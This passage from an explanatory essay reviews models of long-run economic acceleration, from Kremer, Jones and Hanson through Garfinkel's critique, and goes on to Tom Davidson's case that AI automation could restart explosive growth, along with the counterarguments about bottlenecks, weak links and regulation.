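If the next mode were faster by a similar factor, output would double roughly every two weeks. This is a lot to infer from three earlier transitions, one of them from the growth of animal brains to the spread of human hunters. In the model, industry also overtakes the older mode only in 2020, which makes the Industrial Revolution a very slow transition. When Hanson fitted the same model to data ending in 1900, it predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the next century, but output grew 37-fold.

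Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) questions whether the ancient data can support any of these curves. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Jones took his population series from Kremer, so any errors in Kremer's estimates also affect the payments to inventors that Jones inferred.

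Garfinkel also tested for acceleration in the population figures up to 1700. He assumed that population's growth rate is proportional to population raised to some power, where zero means no acceleration. His estimate of that power ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5. Kremer, whose data included the twentieth century, had estimated between 0.9 and 1.4. Jones's 2001 values imply a power of about 0.6, between the two ranges. With land's share at 1/3, the later estimate of φ implies a power of almost exactly zero.

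Garfinkel concludes that a single transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as smooth acceleration. He also finds population an unsatisfying explanation for modern growth, because if ideas get even slightly harder to find, a world with today's population and the technology of 10,000 BC should progress faster than the modern world does. Jones's model can avoid this implication, since such a society would probably reward its inventors very poorly, but this depends on the share of income paid to inventors, which Jones could not observe.

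In the discussion below the post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that discarding bad data does not support the view that growth came in jumps, since growth speeds up gradually in the better data since 1500. He added that population seems to have grown about fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold in the previous 10,000 years, which is far too much. But he accepted that the estimate for AD 1 could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold rise over the earlier period, which is much more plausible.

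David Roodman objected that growth accelerates if the power is anywhere above zero, so rejecting Kremer's value of 1 does not rule out acceleration. However, when he fitted his own accelerating curve to world output up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was surprisingly high compared with the curve's prediction. He therefore thinks acceleration may well have come in bursts. Both he and Garfinkel accept that a history of bursts would still leave a substantial chance of another.

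The case for gradual acceleration since 1500 is reasonably good. For the thousands of years before that, the population data are too poor to distinguish gradual acceleration from a few jumps.

### Five isolated regions

Kremer also offers evidence that depends much less on ancient population estimates. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas at the end of the ice age isolated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. If all five began with similar technology and population density, the larger regions had more people and should have produced more ideas.

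By 1500, these regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australia came third, with hunter-gatherers who used boomerangs and spear-throwers, and Tasmania, which had neither, came fourth. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that the chance of the four inhabited regions falling into this order at random is 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

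The test uses land area in place of early population, but a larger area has advantages besides a larger population. It usually contains more kinds of climate and more wild plants and animals that people can domesticate, which Galor thinks gave some regions an early lead. The model also predicts the order of the regions better than the sizes of the gaps between them. When Kremer adjusts it to match the Old World in 1500, it predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas. His estimate of the actual figure is 0.36, and other researchers' estimates are higher.

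Tasmania also raises a problem for Jones's research equation, in which ideas are never lost. Archaeological evidence shows that the Tasmanians once made bone tools and later lost the ability. Kremer notes that in a model that allows such losses, a small population could stagnate or even die out, although he doubts that the losses matter much for the world as a whole.

Even so, the isolated regions are fairly good evidence that more people produce better technology. This counts against Hansen and Prescott's assumption that productivity grows at the same rate regardless of population. But the regions are little help in judging whether growth accelerated smoothly. Hanson suggests that a larger economy may have more chances to discover a faster mode of growth, in which case the larger regions would have been ahead even if growth had accelerated in sudden jumps.

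### What happens when population shrinks

After the demographic transition, higher output no longer leads to more people, so the loop stops accelerating growth. If φ is below 1 and the number of researchers grows at a constant rate, technology eventually grows at λ/(1−φ) times that rate. This multiple is 1.5 with Jones's 2001 values and about one third with the later estimate. Such growth is called semi-endogenous, and sustaining it requires ever more researchers.

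In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones asks what happens if population instead shrinks at a constant rate. If it falls by 1% a year forever, everyone alive from now on would together live only as many years as today's population would live in a century if it stayed the same size. With a fixed share of people doing research, the total amount of future research is also limited, so technology approaches a ceiling. Assuming technology now improves by 1% a year, that ceiling is about 2.8 times today's level of technology with the 2001 values and about 1.6 times with the later estimate.

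Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet", because living standards stagnate while the population gradually disappears. He finds that if a society waits too long before raising its birth rate, even the best policy may no longer restore growth. His 2022 model has no land, so the remaining people, unlike survivors of the Black Death, do not gain from having more land each. It also assumes that only people can find new ideas.

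## Tom Davidson's argument that AI could restart accelerating growth

In 2020, David Roodman fitted an accelerating curve to 12,000 years of estimates of gross world product, the total output of the world economy in a year. If the curve continued, output would become infinite in about 2047, which nobody expects. The curve can also be used to forecast when growth will become what Tom Davidson calls explosive, meaning that gross world product grows by more than 30% a year. The median forecast for the first such year is 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065. These dates are so near because each tenfold rise in the growth rate took far less time than the one before. In Roodman's data, growth first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900.

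Davidson, then Roodman's colleague at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, does not trust this forecast by default. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), he points out that the curve depends on more output leading to more people, which stopped happening in rich countries in about 1880. The curve also implied growth of about 7% a year by 2019, roughly twice the actual rate.

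Davidson tried starting the forecast from recent growth instead. Each time output rises by 60%, this model picks a past change in the growth rate at random, favouring recent ones, and applies it again. The median date for explosive growth moves to 2093, with a 15% chance that it never comes. But the model still assumes that whatever made growth accelerate in the past is still operating.

### Labour that output can buy

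Davidson then asks what would happen if AI robots could do everything human workers do, at lower cost. People could spend output on building robots, so more output would again mean more labour. The extra labour would find more ideas, which would raise output further. This is the ideas feedback loop of the Malthusian economy, with robots instead of children. Total output could accelerate even if human pay fell towards the cost of running a machine.

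He reaches the same result by treating AI as capital. A firm that keeps buying laptops eventually runs out of people to use them, so each extra laptop adds less. An AI system could replace both the laptop and its user, so adding capital could keep raising output without more workers.

Davidson relies on Jones's 2001 model and on Galor and Weil's for the historical half of the argument. In both, population and technology speed each other up until families become smaller, and growth then stabilises. These models rule out explosive growth because parents have limited time for children and, in Galor and Weil's version, have fewer of them when technology improves faster, but neither limit applies to robots.

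Davidson adds that even if growth came in jumps, anyone who rules out explosive growth has to explain why there will not be another jump.

### Smaller families or harder research

Growth might have stopped accelerating because research became harder rather than because families became smaller. In that case, robots would face the same difficulty, and the historical parallel would be much weaker evidence that AI could restart the acceleration.

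Davidson compares the two explanations by changing one thing at a time. He tries two values for φ: 0.5, which Jones used in 2001, and about −2, which is close to the later estimate from American research. At either value, growth in Jones's model can accelerate if population responds to output, but becomes steady if population grows at a constant rate regardless of output, so Davidson concludes that the response of population made the difference.

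At the lower value, however, growth accelerates only if the exponent on land is fairly low. By Bouscasse and colleagues' estimates, England's was low enough by 1860 but not before industrialisation. The argument therefore works fairly well for the period when acceleration stopped, but less well for the centuries before, unless ideas were easier to find then.

Another difficulty is that when Roodman fits his model, which includes capital, to all 12,000 years of data, research comes out so productive that capital and ideas alone would have kept growth accelerating after families became smaller. Davidson suspects that this estimate partly reflects one-off improvements, such as better institutions for research. The problem disappears when the model uses only data from AD 1000 onwards. Davidson still allows that research becoming harder may be part of the explanation, which seems right.

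### A numerical test

Davidson also tests whether AI could overcome the current difficulty of research. In his model, people, capital and natural resources such as land help produce both goods and ideas. Suppose capital has the same exponent, α, in both activities.

If technology improves by 1% while population and natural resources stay the same, output rises by 1%. People invest some of the gain in capital, which raises output again, and so on. Capital eventually rises by 1/(1−α)%. Because capital also has the exponent α in research, research input rises by α/(1−α)%.

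Meanwhile, new ideas become harder to find. After each 1% improvement in technology, research input must be (1−φ)% higher to keep technology growing at the same percentage rate. Growth therefore accelerates if

α/(1−α) > 1−φ.

Davidson uses the cautious φ of −2, so the left side must exceed 3.

| Capital's exponent | Extra capital from 1% better technology | Extra research input | Does growth accelerate? |
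|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (capital's share of income today) | 1.67% | 0.67% | No |
| 0.75 | 4% | 3% | Tipping point |
| 0.9 (near-full automation) | 10% | 9% | Yes |

In the last row, capital does everything that workers used to do, and the exponent on natural resources is the remaining 0.1. If that exponent were above 0.25, growth would not accelerate even if machines did all the work.

The test also assumes that AI takes over both production and research. If it took over research alone, growth would accelerate only with φ above 0, far from the cautious value. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed many models of this kind, likewise find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not. Davidson replies that automated researchers could work on automating production too.

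Passing the test does not mean that 30% growth would follow quickly. In the models Davidson studied, it could take a few decades even with robots that can do any job, because people need time to build enough of them.

### Davidson's odds

Davidson concluded in 2021 that the probability of explosive growth this century was above 10%. He thought there was a more than 30% chance that people would develop sufficiently advanced AI in time, and a more than one-third chance that explosive growth would follow if they did.

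These are lower bounds, and his own estimate was about 30%. He thought there was a 45% chance of AI that could do any remote job by 2080. Given such AI, he put 80% on a strong tendency towards explosive growth and 75% on no unexpected bottleneck preventing it. Multiplying the three gives 27%. He added that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%. He gave a somewhat higher probability, about 40%, to income per person growing by less than 1.5% a year, because slower population growth would supply fewer new researchers.

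Economists surveyed in 2018 were much more confident that growth would not change dramatically. On average, they forecast that income per person would grow by 2.1% a year until 2100, and none of them gave growth above 6% even a 10% chance. The survey showed them figures for the twentieth century and did not mention AI, so it is unclear how many considered Davidson's scenario.

### Bottlenecks and weak links

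The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, thinks 30% growth is very unlikely. His main reason is that the tasks we are worst at hold back the rest of the economy. In 2018, an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours with one combine. Such advances made corn cheap, and farming shrank from about half of the economy to a couple of percent. Computing power per dollar has grown by more than 30% a year, yet productivity growth in the United States seems, if anything, to have slowed. Self-driving cars would save the driver's labour, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town faster.

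Jones and Davidson disagree about how much AI could raise income before such bottlenecks limited further gains. If AI made half of all tasks infinitely productive, Jones calculates that income would rise by 50%, while Davidson calculates that it would quadruple. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If workers stay in their existing jobs, an elasticity of σ multiplies output by 2^(σ/(1−σ)). This multiplier is 4 with Davidson's elasticity of 2/3, 2 with an elasticity of 1/2, and 1.5 with an elasticity of about 0.37. Output would rise further if workers moved from the automated half to the other half.

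At 30% growth a year, a fourfold rise would take about five years and a 50% rise about eighteen months. Partial automation could therefore cause a burst of explosive growth but could not sustain it. Jones finds a decade of 30% growth more plausible than a century of it.

Davidson also doubts that any essential task will stay with humans forever. People might reorganise work to avoid a task that machines cannot do. Some customers will always want a human carer or priest, but if even one group lacked that preference, its economy could grow explosively and eventually dominate world output.

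Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the slow tasks "weak links". He thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will accelerate growth, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these tasks. People have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than they had in the 1970s, but their productivity has risen far less because somebody still has to decide what to compute.

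Jones and Christopher Tonetti have turned this idea into a growth model. According to a summary of a talk on it by Balsinde (2026), infinite productivity in today's software tasks would raise output by only about 2%. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the model and cites its results that output might be 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. But in the model's fastest scenario, which extends computing's pace of progress to everything, growth reaches 13% by 2040. The blog Bayesian Investor (2026) predicts at least 30% by then, mainly because its author expects automation to come sooner.

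The 2% figure is a reasonable estimate for software that does only what software does now, but not for AI that keeps taking on new tasks, which is the case Davidson has in mind. Weak links are a good reason to expect explosive growth later than AI researchers do, but they do not rule it out. How much later depends on how fast machines take over the remaining tasks.

### Land, energy, chips and regulation

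Even if AI could do every task, it would need chips, electricity, minerals and land. The numerical test already includes land as a fixed factor. More chips and electricity can be produced, but factories and power stations take years to build.

Davidson's replies on this point are mostly analogies. China's economy grew by 9.5% a year for four decades, some businesses grow by 30% a year, and bacteria can double in ten minutes. In each case, much of what growth needs comes from outside. Bacteria multiply that fast only while their food lasts, and a growing firm can hire workers and buy materials from a far larger economy, but the world as a whole has no larger economy to draw on. Davidson says he spent little time on these limits, and his 25% probability of an unexpected bottleneck is one of his less well-supported estimates.

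Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows why building time matters. Most models assume that each improvement immediately speeds up the next, but Ord considers the generation time, which is the time it takes to complete one feedback loop. If the generation time stays fixed, growth can still accelerate, but output cannot become infinite by any particular date, however large each improvement is. Explosive growth requires much less than infinite output. If building factories made each loop take two years, output would have to rise by 69% per loop to grow by an average of 30% a year.

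Regulation could also slow automation. Benjamin Jones expects doctors, lawyers and public-sector unions to resist AI that replaces them, and owners of outdated equipment to resist it too. Davidson agrees that this could cause long delays, but he argues that if a single region allowed full automation, it would grow so fast that others would copy it or fall far behind. This argument gives more reason to doubt a permanent ban than a delay. A region that went ahead alone might also still depend on other countries for chips and energy.

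### Newer models of automated research

Davidson's recent work focuses on a smaller loop, in which AI improves AI software. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the research workforce can grow without new factories. In Jones's research equation, progress then accelerates if λ exceeds 1−φ. In his 2021 report, Davidson cites data implying a φ of 0.85 for machine-learning software, compared with −2 for the whole economy. With φ at 0.85, λ would only need to exceed 0.15.

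Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate a 60% chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. Faster AI progress need not mean equally fast growth in economic output.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which discoveries in one field help research in others, and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if automation spreads fast enough.

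Anton Korinek, one of the four economists behind that simulation, also worked on a much more cautious one with Charles Jones and economists at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), they consider three scenarios for the United States, without saying how likely each is. By 2030, the economy grows by 2.4% a year in the modest scenario, 5.4% in the substantial one and 15.4% in the extreme one, compared with 2% without AI. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work.

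Most of this extra growth comes from AI doing existing work more cheaply. Faster research adds very little. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than without AI, because people still do the physical part of research in this model and new ideas take time to accumulate. The model also leaves out some of the ways in which research speeds up automation, so it cannot produce the runaway growth of the other paper. Korinek and colleagues therefore regard their figure for research as a likely lower bound. The two papers differ so much because they make different assumptions about feedback and physical work, and there is little direct evidence yet on either.

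Capital's share of income reaches 55% in the extreme scenario. Davidson's test gives about 1.2 at that level, well below 3. Growth of 15% a year would be unprecedented for the United States outside wartime, but it would not show that the economy had passed his tipping point.

### Automated research and economic growth so far

AI already does some of the work of AI research. Ord's examples include finding better algorithms for training neural networks, helping to write the code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them. He calls these examples minor, and they do not show how much faster AI is improving as a result. Davidson and Houlden's forecast, by contrast, is about fully automated research.

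The wider economy shows no sign of accelerating yet. American growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, as Charles Jones notes, and Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labour market so far as relatively muted. In an earlier study that Davidson discusses, the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of approaching explosive growth in American data up to 2014. Five of his seven tests found none, and the other two suggested a date of around 2100.

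Davidson took the Nordhaus results as a reason to doubt that explosive growth would come within two decades. They are less useful now because the data end before the recent advances in AI. Current figures are also weak evidence for or against explosive growth. Only 18% of American firms used AI in late 2025, and Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios hardly diverge until after 2027. Growth of 2% in 2026 is therefore compatible with all three scenarios, but the same rate in 2030 would rule out the extreme one.
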